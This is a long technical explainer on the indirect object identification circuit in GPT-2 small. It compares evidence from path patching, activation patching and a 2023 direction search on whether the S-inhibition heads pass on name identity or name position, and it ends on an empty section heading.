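# Do S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small signal by name or by position?

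## The task, the heads and the two candidate signals

Indirect object identification (IOI) is a sentence-completion task that researchers use in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a trained network's behaviour through its internal components. Each prompt names two people, repeats one of the names, and stops where the other name should come next. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the correct next word is "Mary". GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, nearly always gives the correct name a higher probability than the repeated one, and it is small enough for researchers to trace the computation part by part.

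In *Interpretability in the Wild*, which later studies build on, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found four components whose output keeps the model from repeating "John". They called these components S-inhibition heads. Their output could identify the name "John" itself (a token signal) or the place where "John" first appeared in the opening clause (a position signal).

### The task and its measure

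The name that appears once, and that correctly completes the sentence, is the indirect object, or IO. The repeated name is the subject of the second clause, or S. Its two occurrences are S1 and S2, and END is the last token of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction. (A token is the unit of text that the model processes; every name in the dataset is a single token.)

The names in the opening clause can come in either order. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", IO comes first. Researchers call this ABBA order, where A is IO, B is S, and the last letter stands for the missing answer. In "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", S comes first, which gives BABA order. The answer to both is "Mary". Wang and colleagues generated prompts in both orders from 15 sentence templates. They took the names from a list of 100 English first names,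 and the places and objects from a list of 20 common words.

The model computes a score called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and a higher logit means a higher probability. The usual measure on this task is the logit difference, the logit for IO minus the logit for S. It equals the log-odds between the two names, so a positive value means the model gives the right name a higher probability. Wang and colleagues measured a mean logit difference of 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, and IO was more probable than S in 99.3% of them. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) point out in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that a difference of about 3.5 makes IO about 33 times as probable as S. IO's probability averaged only 49%, because the model also assigns probability to tokens that are neither name. The logit difference excludes those tokens, and it doesn't change when both names' logits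 rise equally.

### What an attention head does

GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads in each. Layers and heads are numbered from zero, and 7.3 means head 3 of layer 7. At each token the model keeps a vector of 768 numbers called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a running sum. It starts as an embedding of the token and its position, and each layer adds its output. An early head's output is therefore part of the input to every later layer at that token, and researchers can calculate its share of that input.

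An attention head moves information from one token to another. The receiving token supplies a query vector, and that token and each earlier one supply a key vector. The head takes the dot product of the query with each key and converts the resulting scores into attention weights that sum to one, so queries and keys determine where the head attends. Each of these tokens also supplies a value vector, which determines what information the head moves from it. The head adds the weighted sum of the values, after a further linear map, to the receiving token's residual stream.

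### From the repeated name to the answer

Wang and colleagues found a circuit, meaning a subset of the model's components that accounts for most of the model's performance on a task. Their circuit contains 26 heads in seven classes. Together the heads find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

The computation starts at S2, the second "John". Duplicate token heads, mainly 0.1 and 3.0, attend from S2 to S1. Induction heads, mainly 5.5 and 6.9, attend from S2 to the token after S1. They attend there because previous token heads (2.2 and 4.11) have copied information about S1 to that token. The duplicate token heads and induction heads both add information to the residual stream at S2 that "John" has occurred before.

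The S-inhibition heads act next, at END. They attend mainly to S2, with an average weight of 0.51 over the four heads, and copy information from there into the residual stream at END. They do not attend to S1 directly, so any information they carry about S1's position must come from the heads that acted earlier at S2.

In the last step, the name mover heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, attend from END to the names in the sentence and raise the logit of whichever name they attend to. On average they put a weight of 0.59 on IO. To check the copying separately, Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name token after the model's first layer, passed it through a name mover's value and output matrices, and converted the result into logits. For all three heads, the original name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The name movers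 would copy "John" as readily as "Mary", so the model's answer depends on which name they attend to.

Two further classes of head complicate measurement. Negative name movers (10.7 and 11.10) lower the logit of the name they attend to. Eight backup name movers take over when the regular ones are disabled. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three regular name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. A small effect from disabling a head is therefore weak evidence that the head does little in the intact model.

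The model's behaviour also shows that repetition matters. Wang and colleagues added a sentence that repeats IO as well, such as "Mary had a good day", between the opening that names both people and the clause in which John gives something away. The mean logit difference dropped to 1.23, and the model preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of cases. Adding a sentence that repeated S instead slightly improved performance, so the added length can't explain the drop.

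### How path patching picked out the four heads

Wang and colleagues traced the circuit backwards from the output using path patching, which measures how much one head directly affects another component, excluding effects that pass through other heads. Each test uses an ordinary IOI prompt and a counterpart from the same template with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". No name repeats in the counterpart, so nothing in it determines the answer.

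Wang et al. first used path patching to find the heads that directly affect the logits, and identified the name movers. They then looked for what steers the name movers' attention. Values seemed an unlikely route, since the name movers copy the names they attend to. Keys at IO also seemed unlikely, because IO comes early in the sentence, before the model can tell which name will recur. This left the queries at END as the most likely route.

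To test one candidate head, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Run the model on both prompts and store every head's output.
2. Run it again on the IOI prompt, holding every head at its stored output except the candidate, which takes its output from the three-name prompt. Record the queries that the name movers would compute from this altered input.
3. Run the IOI prompt a last time with only the name movers' queries replaced by the recorded ones, and measure the logit difference.

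In the test, the logit difference dropped markedly for heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, averaged over more than 200 pairs of prompts. When Wang and colleagues patched all four at once, the name movers attended more to S1 and less to IO. The four heads therefore normally reduce attention to S1, which is why they are called S-inhibition heads.

A separate test indicates how much the circuit depends on these four heads, which overlap in function but contribute unequally. With all four disabled, the circuit's mean logit difference was 0.24, close to no preference. Restoring 8.10 alone brought it to 1.01, 7.9 alone to 0.92, 8.6 alone to 0.86 and 7.3 alone to only 0.43.

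The model's weights give some further support for the link. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, studied how the four S-inhibition heads feed the query of name mover 9.9 (query composition). They split each head's output matrix into 64 simple components and calculated how strongly each one feeds into the name mover's attention. A single component stood out in every head; in 8.6 the strongest was five standard deviations above the average. They then removed the strongest component from one head at a time and measured the name mover's attention to IO minus its attention to S1. Removal generally cut this gap by 7 to 14%, although removing the component from 7.3 had little effect.

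None of these results settles what the heads transmit. The three-name prompts contain no repeated name, so they have no S1 whose position a head could encode. Patching from them removes both the token signal and the position signal, so the logit difference would fall whichever one the name movers use.

### The two hypotheses in algebra

The difference between the hypotheses is easiest to see in the name movers' attention scores. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, write a score as a bilinear form, which is separately linear in the residual streams of the attending token and the token it attends to. This lets one calculate how much an earlier head's output contributes to a later head's score.

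Let h be the output that the S-inhibition heads add at END, and let x be the rest of the residual stream there. A name mover multiplies their sum by its query matrix W_Q and takes the dot product with k_j, the key of the token at position j:

score_j = (W_Q x)·k_j + (W_Q h)·k_j

The second term is the S-inhibition heads' direct contribution. The formula ignores layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before each layer. Makelov and colleagues defend this simplification by arguing that the scale varies little between examples in a trained model, so the map from residual stream to attention scores is close to linear. The formula also omits effects that reach the name movers through intermediate layers.

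For the choice between two names only the gap between their scores matters. In GPT-2 small the head divides each score by 8, the square root of its 64 dimensions, before it exponentiates and normalises. The ratio of attention on IO to attention on S1 is therefore the exponential of one eighth of the gap. The S-inhibition heads contribute this much to the gap:

(W_Q h)·(k_IO − k_S1)

To be useful, h must have a positive product with the difference between the two keys. What distinguishes the keys? One stands for "Mary" and the other for "John", and they also stand in different places. As a rough approximation, write each key as the sum of a name part and a place part:

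k_j ≈ n(name at j) + p(place of j)

GPT-2's input has this form exactly, because the model starts by adding a token embedding to a position embedding. By layers 9 and 10 the vector at each name has passed through many layers, and the sum is only a convenient model of what the key contains. "Place" could then mean several things, such as an index in the sentence, a rank among the names or a distance from some other token. Substituting the sum into the gap gives two terms:

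T = (W_Q h)·[n(IO) − n(S)]

P = (W_Q h)·[p(place of IO) − p(place of S1)]

A pure token signal makes T positive and leaves P at zero. To produce it, h must vary with the identity of S, so that it differs between prompts that repeat "John" and prompts that repeat "Mary", but it can be the same in ABBA and BABA prompts. The signal would also reduce attention to S2, because the same name appears there.

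A pure position signal makes P positive and leaves T at zero. In this case, h must differ between ABBA and BABA prompts but can stay the same for every pair of names. In the simplest version, h needs only two values, one that steers attention away from the first name and one that steers it away from the second. A token signal would need a distinct value for each of the 100 names in the dataset.

An S-inhibition head could also signal both name and position, since its output vector of 768 numbers has ample room for the two. Wang and colleagues reported that these heads do transmit both kinds of information.

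### Why ordinary prompts cannot separate them

On any normal IOI prompt the two signals favour the same answer. The table shows this for every arrangement of "Mary" and "John".

| Opening names | Repeated name | Order | Token signal steers away from | Position signal steers away from | Answer under either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | John | ABBA | "John" | the second name | Mary |
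| John and Mary | John | BABA | "John" | the first name | Mary |
| John and Mary | Mary | ABBA | "Mary" | the second name | John |
| Mary and John | Mary | BABA | "Mary" | the first name | John |

More prompts of the same kind would not separate the two signals, because avoiding the repeated name always means avoiding the position where it first appeared. The model's ordinary behaviour depends on T + P, so a model with a large T and no P would answer exactly like one with a large P and no T.

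Separating the terms requires an h that does not match the sentence the name movers are processing, and activation patching can provide one. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the basic method. The experimenter runs the model on a source prompt and saves an internal activation, then runs the model on a destination prompt, replacing the original activation with the saved one, and observes how the output changes. Unlike in path patching, the replacement can affect everything later in the model.

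A patch shows only the effect of whatever differs between the two prompts, so the choice of source matters. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with variants of an IOI prompt in BABA order, "John and Mary … John". Replacing only the final John, to give "John and Mary … Mary", changes both which name is IO and where IO stands, so a patch between these two prompts would again mix the signals. Using "Mary and John … Mary" instead changes which name is IO but keeps IO in the same position.

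The reverse case keeps the repeated name and changes its position. Suppose we patch the output of all four S-inhibition heads from the source "John and Mary … John" into the destination "Mary and John … John". The name that h identifies is still right, because "John" is the repeated name in both prompts. The position is now wrong, because h steers attention away from the first name, which is "Mary" in the destination. The name part of the keys still favours "Mary" by T, but the position part now favours "John" by P, so the heads' contribution to the gap becomes T − P.

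## The 2022 patching experiments that separated the two signals

When Wang and colleagues made this patch, the mean logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99, and GPT-2 small switched to the wrong name. At −0.99, S is about 2.7 times as probable as IO. Position therefore had a larger effect than the name, so P is larger than T in the algebra above.

This patch is one of six conditions in an experiment that crosses right, wrong and unrelated names with right and wrong positions. The other conditions make it possible to measure the size of each signal and check whether the two effects are additive.

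### Six source prompts

Take "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" as the destination prompt in every condition. Only the source changes. Wang and colleagues made the sources by editing the original prompt in three ways:

- Random renaming replaces both names with random ones and leaves every name in its place. The two occurrences of "John" get the same replacement. The position signal stays right, but the token signal now identifies a name that does not occur in the destination.
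- The IO↔S1 flip swaps the two names in the opening clause, which gives the source of the patch just described. The token signal stays right and the position signal is wrong.
- The IO←S2 replacement puts "Mary" in the second clause instead of "John". "Mary" becomes the repeated name, and she stands first, so both signals are wrong.

The remaining two sources combine these edits. Random renaming followed by a flip puts an unrelated name in the wrong position. The IO←S2 replacement followed by a flip produces "John and Mary … Mary", where the repeated name is wrong but comes second, as "John" does in the destination prompt. Including the unedited prompt, there are six sources.

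| Names in the source | Repeated name stands second, as in the destination | Repeated name stands first |
|---|---|---|
| Original | When Mary and John went to the store, John gave | When John and Mary went to the store, John gave |
| Random | When Sarah and Tom went to the store, Tom gave | When Tom and Sarah went to the store, Tom gave |
| Swapped | When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave | When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave |

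For a destination in BABA order the places are the other way round.

Every one of these sources contains a repeated name, unlike the three-name prompts used to find the heads. This matters because the fact that some name occurs twice is also information. The companion post *Some Lessons Learned from Studying Indirect Object Identification* describes an early mistake of this kind. The team replaced the outputs of the induction and duplicate token heads with averages over IOI prompts, which had little effect. The averages no longer identified the repeated name, but they still encoded that there was one. Because a name is repeated in every source in the six-cell experiment, that fact can't explain differences between the cells, and the experiment can't measure how much it contributes.

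### Why all four heads change together

The experiment patches all four S-inhibition heads at once and lets the model recompute everything after them.

Patching one head at a time would give a result that is harder to interpret. The four heads overlap in function, so the three unpatched heads would still supply the correct signals while the fourth supplied an altered one. Heads 8.6 and 8.10 also come a layer after 7.3 and 7.9, so patching only in layer 7 could change what they compute. Replacing all four outputs ensures that they come from the same source prompt. However, the experiment then gives only one figure for the group, so it can't distinguish a head that carries only the token signal from one that carries both.

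Wang and colleagues recomputed the later heads because those heads respond to one another. Path patching ignores these responses, which can be large. For example, when the team disabled the three regular name movers, negative name mover 10.7 went from lowering the logit difference to raising it. If a patch moves a name mover's attention from "Mary" to "John", the negative and backup name movers will also adjust, and a realistic measurement has to include that.

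Recomputing everything also means that the result covers every route from the four heads to the output, including routes that bypass the name movers' attention, such as the direct route to the logits. After the team disabled the name movers, the S-inhibition heads were among the heads that directly raised the logit difference. Some of the token signal's measured effect could therefore come from the four heads acting directly on the names' logits.

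### The six logit differences

The table gives the mean logit difference in each condition, with the cost of inverting either signal worked out in the margins.

| Token signal | Original position signal | Inverted position signal | Cost of inverting position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 (baseline) | −0.99 | 4.54 |
| Random | 2.45 | −1.96 | 4.41 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 | 4.93 |
| Cost of inverting token | 1.78 | 2.17 | |

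Position determines the sign of the logit difference between IO and S in every row. The model still makes IO about six times as probable as S when the position is right and the name is wrong, but it makes S more probable when the position is wrong and the name is right. Inverting the position signal lowers the logit difference by 4.4 to 4.9, which is two to three times the drop of 1.8 to 2.2 from inverting the token signal.

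The token signal still matters, because replacing the right name with a random one lowers the logit difference by about 1 whether the position is right or wrong. The table would have three identical rows if the heads signaled only by position, and two identical columns if they signaled only by token.

These values come from the 2022 preprint. Wang and colleagues reported 26 heads in the circuit there, but 28 in the abstract of the version they published at the ICLR conference in 2023.

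### What happens to the name movers' attention

The explanation so far assumes that the patches work by redirecting the name movers. To check this, Wang and colleagues plotted the name movers' attention before and after two of the patches. With both signals inverted, the name movers attended to S1 and copied it instead of IO. With random names and the original position, their attention shifted only partway toward S1. The logit differences follow the same pattern, at −3.16 in the first condition and 2.45 in the second.

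They concluded from the experiment that the two signals together account for the whole average difference between attention to IO and attention to S1. The reversal under the IO←S2 replacement is good evidence that the four heads control the name movers' choice. But it is weaker evidence that name and position are all the heads transmit, because the replacement also inverts any other information in their output that depends on which of the two names is repeated.

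The plots do not include the IO↔S1 flip, the condition in which the right name competes with the wrong position, so the shift in attention there is inferred from the logit difference of −0.99. The inference is reasonable because the more a name mover attends to a name, the more strongly its output favours that name (correlation above 0.81 over 500 samples). But the direct route to the logits could account for part of the result.

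### Deriving the linear fit

Wang and colleagues summarised the table in one formula. Let S_pos be 1 when the position signal is original and −1 when it is inverted. Let S_tok be 1 for the original name, 0 for a random name and −1 for the inverted one. Then

logit difference ≈ 2.31·S_pos + 0.99·S_tok

Ordinary least squares on the six cells reproduces both coefficients. Each position value occurs once with each token value, so the two variables are uncorrelated and each coefficient has its own simple formula. For position, subtract the sum of the right-hand column from the sum of the left-hand column and divide by six:

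(7.77 + 6.11) / 6 = 2.31

For the token signal the random row drops out, because S_tok is zero there. Subtract the sum of the bottom row from the sum of the top row and divide by four:

(2.56 + 1.39) / 4 = 0.99

Each coefficient is half the drop in logit difference caused by inverting its signal, and the position coefficient is 2.3 times the token coefficient. The next table compares the measurements with this fit and with a version that adds a constant term of 0.28.

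| Position, token | Measured | Fit | Error | Fit plus 0.28 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, original | 3.55 | 3.30 | 0.25 | 3.58 | −0.03 |
| Original, random | 2.45 | 2.31 | 0.14 | 2.59 | −0.14 |
| Original, inverted | 1.77 | 1.32 | 0.45 | 1.60 | 0.17 |
| Inverted, original | −0.99 | −1.32 | 0.33 | −1.04 | 0.05 |
| Inverted, random | −1.96 | −2.31 | 0.35 | −2.03 | 0.07 |
| Inverted, inverted | −3.16 | −3.30 | 0.14 | −3.02 | −0.14 |

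The mean absolute error of the original fit is 0.28, or about 8% of the baseline, while the paper gives 7%. The difference is too large to come from rounding in the published table, but it doesn't affect the argument.

All six errors have the same sign. The formula has no constant, so its predictions are symmetric around zero, and the measured values are slightly higher than predicted. The best constant is the mean of the six cells, 0.28. Adding it leaves the two coefficients unchanged and cuts the mean error to 0.10, about 3% of the baseline.

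### Where the constant comes from

The constant comes from a symmetry in the design. Changing only the name in the second clause turns the destination "Mary and John … John" into "Mary and John … Mary", which changes the correct answer from "Mary" to "John". Both destinations receive the same patched source output.

If the second-clause name could influence the answer only through the four S-inhibition heads, the patch would overwrite that influence, and the model would produce identical logits for the two destinations. The logit difference would keep its size but change its sign, because the names in the IO and S roles are swapped.

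Whether a patched signal is right depends on the prompt that receives it. An output that steers away from "John" and from the second name has both signals right for "Mary and John … John" and both wrong for "Mary and John … Mary". The cell with both signals inverted should therefore be −3.55, the negative of the 3.55 baseline. The two random cells should also be equal in size and opposite in sign, as should the two cells in which one signal is right and the other wrong. This holds for the averages if the dataset draws both names from the same list and uses the two orders equally often.

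The measured cells come close:

- 3.55 and −3.16 sum to 0.39.
- 2.45 and −1.96 sum to 0.49.
- 1.77 and −0.99 sum to 0.78.

Perfect mirror images would sum to zero. Half the average of these sums, 0.28, is the missing constant. It estimates how much the second-clause name helps the right answer by routes that bypass the four heads. It is only about 8% of the baseline, so those heads carry most of what the model uses to choose between the names. The isolated circuit gave a similar remainder of 0.24 with all four heads disabled, but the set-ups differ enough that the match may be chance.

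### How strong the evidence for additivity is

Because of the mirror symmetry, the near-perfect fit is weaker evidence than it seems that two independent signals each contribute a fixed amount. In the four corner cells, each signal is either original or inverted. If these cells form mirror pairs, they contain only two independent values, and a formula with two coefficients can match any two values exactly. Inverting the token signal would then cause the same drop in both columns however the signals interacted. The similarity between 1.78 and 2.17, and between 4.54 and 4.93, was therefore to be expected once the four heads proved to carry nearly all the relevant information.

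The random row is therefore the real test of whether the effects add. If they do, a random name should put the logit difference halfway between its values for the right and the wrong name. With the original position, the halfway point is 2.66 and the measured value is 2.45. With the inverted position, they are −2.08 and −1.96. The effects are approximately additive in this test, but both measured values are slightly closer to zero than predicted, and inverting position lowers the logit difference by about 7% less with random names than it does on average in the other two rows.

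The random cells lie closer to zero than the halfway points, which is a little surprising. If a name mover divided its attention between IO and S1 alone, the difference between its two attention weights would be tanh(gap/16), where "gap" is the difference between the two scores before the division by 8. This curve flattens as the gap grows, so adding the right name to an already correct position should help less than adding the wrong name hurts, and the random cells should lie further from zero than the halfway points. Random renaming may slightly weaken the position signal, or the deviation may be noise, since the published table has no standard errors.

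Even exact additivity would not show that the model has separate mechanisms for name and position, because the outputs of attention heads add up in the residual stream whatever they contain. Two heads that each transmitted some of both signals would give the name movers the same sum as one head that transmitted only names and another that transmitted only positions. The experiment replaces all four heads together, so it can't distinguish these arrangements.

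The random row does show that at least part of the position signal works across names. If the heads had an unrelated code for every combination of name and position, such as one for "John, second" and another for "Tom, second", an output computed for "Tom" would be useless in a sentence about "Mary" and "John". Instead, it leaves a logit difference of 2.45 when the position is right and −1.96 when it is wrong. *Some Lessons Learned* draws a more cautious conclusion from patches between ABBA and BABA prompts, which it describes as initial evidence that the heads move positional information.

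No condition isolates the token signal in the same way. The experiment has a random name but no neutral position, so it measures the effect of the name only when the position signal is either right or wrong. The formula predicts the result at S_pos = 0, where only the name would affect the answer, but the experiment did not test this prediction.

"Position" here also means everything that changes when the two opening names trade places. All 15 templates join the names with "and", so the swap always moves S1 by two tokens. This changes the repeated name's order (first or second), its index in the sentence and its distance from S2 at the same time. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that they could not fully explain what the signal encodes, although a test with longer prefixes gave evidence against the absolute index.

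### Is a random name neutral?

The coding S_tok = 0 assumes that a random name favours neither IO nor S. This is almost guaranteed to hold on average because the dataset assigns names to the two roles at random, so a signal to avoid "Tom" should not systematically reduce attention to S more than to IO.

A single prompt is another matter. In the notation of the previous section, a random name contributes

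(W_Q h_random)·[n(IO) − n(S)]

This is zero only if the random name's signal affects the two keys equally. The key for "Tom" may be more like the key for "John" than the key for "Mary", for instance because the model represents men's and women's names differently. Avoiding "Tom" would then partly mean avoiding "John" too. In another prompt the similarity would favour the wrong answer, and the two effects would cancel in the mean.

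A random name could also change attention to both names. If it lowered both attention scores equally, the ratio of attention between the names would stay the same, but more attention would go to other tokens and the name movers would copy less of either name. The logit difference would then shrink towards zero with either position signal. The random row shows this pattern, though the deviations are too small to establish the cause.

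### What the averages conceal

Each cell is a mean over many prompts. *Some Lessons Learned* reports a standard deviation of about 40% for the ordinary logit difference, presumably of the mean, which would be about 1.4. A normal distribution with that spread around 3.55 would put 0.6% of prompts below zero. GPT-2 small gives S a higher logit than IO in 0.7% of prompts, so the approximation is good. If the spread stayed the same under the IO↔S1 flip, the mean would be −0.99 but about a quarter of the prompts would still favour IO. The position signal can therefore be 2.3 times as strong as the token signal on average and still be the weaker one in some prompts.

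The team had no good explanation for the variation. They thought it likely that the model uses slightly different circuits for different templates, and that the one they had found was the most active across the whole set. They did not investigate differences between individual examples, because they always averaged over the full distribution. According to a later review posted under *Some Lessons Learned*, a referee of the conference paper also questioned the use of the mean logit difference instead of the mean absolute one. This matters here because opposite deviations cancel out in a mean. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani et al., 2024) argues more broadly that explaining a narrow set of prompt formats gives limited insight into the full model.

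There is some evidence that the position signal does not depend on the template. In *Tiny Mech Interp Projects*, Nanda credits Variengien with observing that the heads convey the same positional information in formats where the names are at different absolute positions, and that patching between those formats works. This doesn't establish that the signal is equally strong in every template, or that the token signal also transfers.

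Averaging over both name orders also hides whether the heads signal position in both orders or in only one. Suppose they produced a position signal in ABBA prompts but not in BABA prompts. In an ABBA destination, the flip would replace a helpful signal with nothing. In a BABA destination, it would replace nothing with a signal against the second name, which is harmful because that name is IO. On average, the position contribution would go from half the signal's strength in favour of IO to half its strength against IO. A position signal of half the strength in both orders would give the same two averages.

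## The position direction found in 2023

The 2022 patches replaced the entire output of the four S-inhibition heads at END, so they measured the strength of the position signal but not its form. The simplest version of the signal needs only two values, so the model could store it as one number along a single direction in the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues looked for that direction.

The 2023 search for a position direction was run on the residual stream at END after layer 8. All four S-inhibition heads have added their output by then, and the first name mover acts in the next layer, so anything the S-inhibition heads pass to the name movers at END must be in that residual stream vector.

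### Patching one direction

Ordinary activation patching replaces a whole activation. To patch a single direction, take a vector v of length 1, a source prompt A and a destination prompt B. Let p_A = v·act_A and p_B = v·act_B be the projections of the two activations on v. The patched activation is

act_B + (p_A − p_B)v

This patch sets the destination's value along v to the source's and leaves everything perpendicular to v unchanged. If ABBA prompts had a projection of 3 and BABA prompts −3, patching from ABBA into BABA would add 6v.

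The patch can change the answer only if the two prompts' activations differ along v and later components respond to v. Let Δ be act_A − act_B, and let g be the gradient of the model's preference between the names with respect to the activation. In a linear approximation, the patch has an effect of (Δ·v)(g·v), while replacing the whole activation has an effect of Δ·g.

### v_grad: what the name movers respond to

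Makelov and colleagues computed the first direction, v_grad, from the name movers' attention. For each prompt and each of the three name movers, they took the difference between the attention scores of the two opening names and computed its gradient with respect to the residual stream at END. This gradient is the direction in which a small change shifts attention most strongly from one name to the other. They averaged the gradients over a large sample of prompts and the three heads, then scaled the result to length 1.

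The approximation used earlier, in which each key is a name part plus a place part, explains the averaging. For one prompt and one head the gradient is roughly

W_Qᵀ[n(first name) − n(second name)] + W_Qᵀ[p(first place) − p(second place)]

The name term varies between prompts. "Mary and John" contributes n(Mary) − n(John), and "John and Mary" contributes n(John) − n(Mary). If the dataset draws names at random, both orders are equally likely, so the name terms average to about zero over many prompts. The place term is the same in every prompt, so it remains in the average.

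This works only if the subtraction is by place in the sentence rather than by role (S or IO). The main text describes a difference between S and IO, but the appendix specifies the third and fifth tokens, where the two names always stand. With S minus IO, the place term would have opposite signs in ABBA and BABA prompts, so averaging over both orders would cancel it too. The keys do not depend on the roles, because the model computes them before it reaches S2.

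Averaging removes name identity from the direction, but the heads' outputs may still vary by name along it. For example, their output for "John" could have a larger projection on v_grad than their output for "Tom".

A calculation using the keys and the pseudoinverse of the query matrix gave broadly similar results. Both methods need keys from sample prompts, whereas Merullo and colleagues extracted their components from the weights alone.

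### v_resid: training on the model's answers

The second direction, v_resid, comes from distributed alignment search (DAS), a method that Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023. DAS uses gradient descent to find a subspace where patching changes the model's output the way changing a chosen variable would. Here the variable is name order, and the subspace has one dimension. The training objective uses only the model's predictions, with no assumptions about attention.

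Suppose the destination prompt is "Mary and John … John", in ABBA order. If the source prompt is also in ABBA order, training rewards a patch that favours "Mary". If the source is in BABA order, it rewards a patch that favours "John". Half of the training pairs used the same two names in both prompts. In the other half, the prompts had no names in common, so copying the identity of the repeated name would not help. Training therefore favours a direction that encodes order in a way that works across different names.

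Makelov and colleagues trained on several hundred pairs and found essentially the same results with more. They divided 216 names, 144 objects and 75 places equally between training and test sets. They used two sentence templates for training, one about an argument and one about having fun somewhere, and a third for testing, about two people working together. GPT-2 small gave IO a higher logit than S on about 99% of the test prompts, with a mean difference of about 3.3.

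They also checked for overfitting by training directions on only two names in one template. These directions worked much better on the training prompts than on the full test set, so the variety of names matters. The effect was still strongest at layer 8, and directions in layers far from the S-inhibition heads and name movers had little effect.

### How far one number changes the answer

The main measure is the fractional logit difference decrease, or FLDD:

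FLDD = 1 − (logit difference after the patch) / (logit difference before it)

A value of 0% means the patch has no effect on average, and a value above 100% means the patched model prefers the wrong name on average. A second measure, interchange accuracy, is the share of patched runs in which the model predicts S. Each test patch used two prompts that had the same names in the same roles and differed only in the order of the opening names.

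| Patch at END after layer 8 | FLDD | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| v_resid | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| v_resid, part that the name movers' queries can read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| v_resid, remaining part | 13.9% | 0.4% |
| v_grad | 111.5% | 45.1% |
| v_grad, part that the name movers' queries can read | 106.5% | 40.6% |
| v_grad, remaining part | 2.2% | 0.0% |

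An FLDD of 140.7% corresponds to a drop in the mean logit difference from 3.3 to about −1.3, so changing one number is enough to reverse the model's average preference.

FLDD and the share of predictions flipped can disagree. Makelov and colleagues describe an FLDD above 100% as success in more than half of cases, but v_grad has an FLDD of 111.5% and flips only 45.1% of predictions. Large drops in logit difference on some prompts can raise the mean, and S may also overtake IO without becoming the model's top prediction, because another token may rank higher.

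It may seem odd that v_resid has a larger effect than the whole residual stream that contains it. The linear approximation explains how this can happen. For a single pair of prompts, the direction with the largest effect lies midway between Δ and g, and its effect is

½(|Δ||g| + Δ·g)

This is never smaller than the full patch's effect, Δ·g, and equals it only when Δ and g point the same way. DAS searches for the largest effect, so we can expect it to exceed the full patch, and the excess does not mean that the model's own position signal is that strong. A patch along g has an effect of exactly Δ·g. Consistent with this, v_grad comes fairly close to the full patch, at 111.5% against 123.6%. Makelov and colleagues suggest that v_resid does better than v_grad because it can also influence later heads besides the three name movers, such as the backup name movers.

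### Evidence that the model uses the direction

The cosine similarity between v_resid and v_grad is 0.78, whereas two random directions in this space typically have a cosine similarity of a few hundredths. Because one method started from the name movers' attention and the other from the model's answers, their agreement is good evidence that both found something the name movers read.

The name movers' query matrices together read a 192-dimensional subspace of the residual stream. Projecting onto this subspace keeps 91% of v_resid's length and 98% of v_grad's, compared with about half for a random vector. Patching only the part inside the subspace retains most of the effect, as the table shows.

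Patching tests the effect of changing a direction, so Makelov and colleagues also measured what the model writes along v_resid in ordinary runs. They calculated the dot product of v_resid with the output of every attention head and MLP at END. Most of the dot products were small, and only those of the S-inhibition heads differed between ABBA and BABA prompts. This connects the direction to the four heads that Wang and colleagues had identified by path patching. DAS also found similar directions when trained on only some of the four heads.

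The evidence from ordinary text is weaker. Makelov and colleagues searched samples from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages that resembles GPT-2's training data, for places where the projection on the direction was especially high or low. They show selected passages with the name movers' attention and the changes caused by ablating the direction. They observed that the direction was active at words where the model predicts a repeated name. These examples suggest that the direction has a role outside the IOI templates, but they come without a count or an error rate, so they do not measure how reliably it signals position there.

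### Comparison with the 2022 result

In the 2022 table, reversing position while keeping the right name took the mean logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99. In terms of FLDD this is

1 − (−0.99 / 3.55) ≈ 128%

Patching the full residual stream gave 123.6% for the same reversal of name order, and patching the two directions individually gave 111.5% and 140.7%. Patching one direction can therefore have about as large an effect as Wang and colleagues obtained by replacing the full output of four heads.

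The match is only approximate, partly because the data differ. The 2023 test set used one template instead of 15, and the names were always at the third and fifth tokens. Makelov and colleagues report, however, that their results also hold with shifted templates. The interventions differ too. A full residual stream patch transfers all the information about name order that has reached END by layer 8, including any that bypassed the S-inhibition heads.

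The two studies also average differently. The 128% is one mean divided by another, while the 2023 figures are means of per-prompt ratios, which give more weight to prompts with small initial logit differences. If a patch lowers the logit difference by 4.5 on two prompts that start at 2 and 5, the FLDDs are 225% and 90%, with a mean of 158%, but the ratio of the means is only 129%. Gaps of ten or twenty points between the two studies therefore have no clear meaning.

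### What fixed names leave untested

The two prompts in each test pair repeat the same name and differ only in its place, so the token signal should be the same in both, and patching between them should not change it. The high FLDD shows that v_resid can switch the order information, but not whether v_resid also carries information about names, or where in the residual stream the token signal lies.

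A complementary test would keep the repeated name in the same position but change which name it is. For the destination "Mary and John … John", one of the 2022 sources, "John and Mary … Mary", would work. Patching along a pure position direction should leave the logit difference almost unchanged. Patching the rest of the residual stream should lower it, because the rest would contain the token signal. The reported patches include neither measurement.

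The training pairs with four different names partly address this. When such a pair has the same order in both prompts, training penalises a direction that disturbs the right answer. But the published scores are for pairs with matching names, so they don't show how much the projection varies from name to name, or whether the token signal has a compact direction of its own.

### The false positive in MLP layer 8

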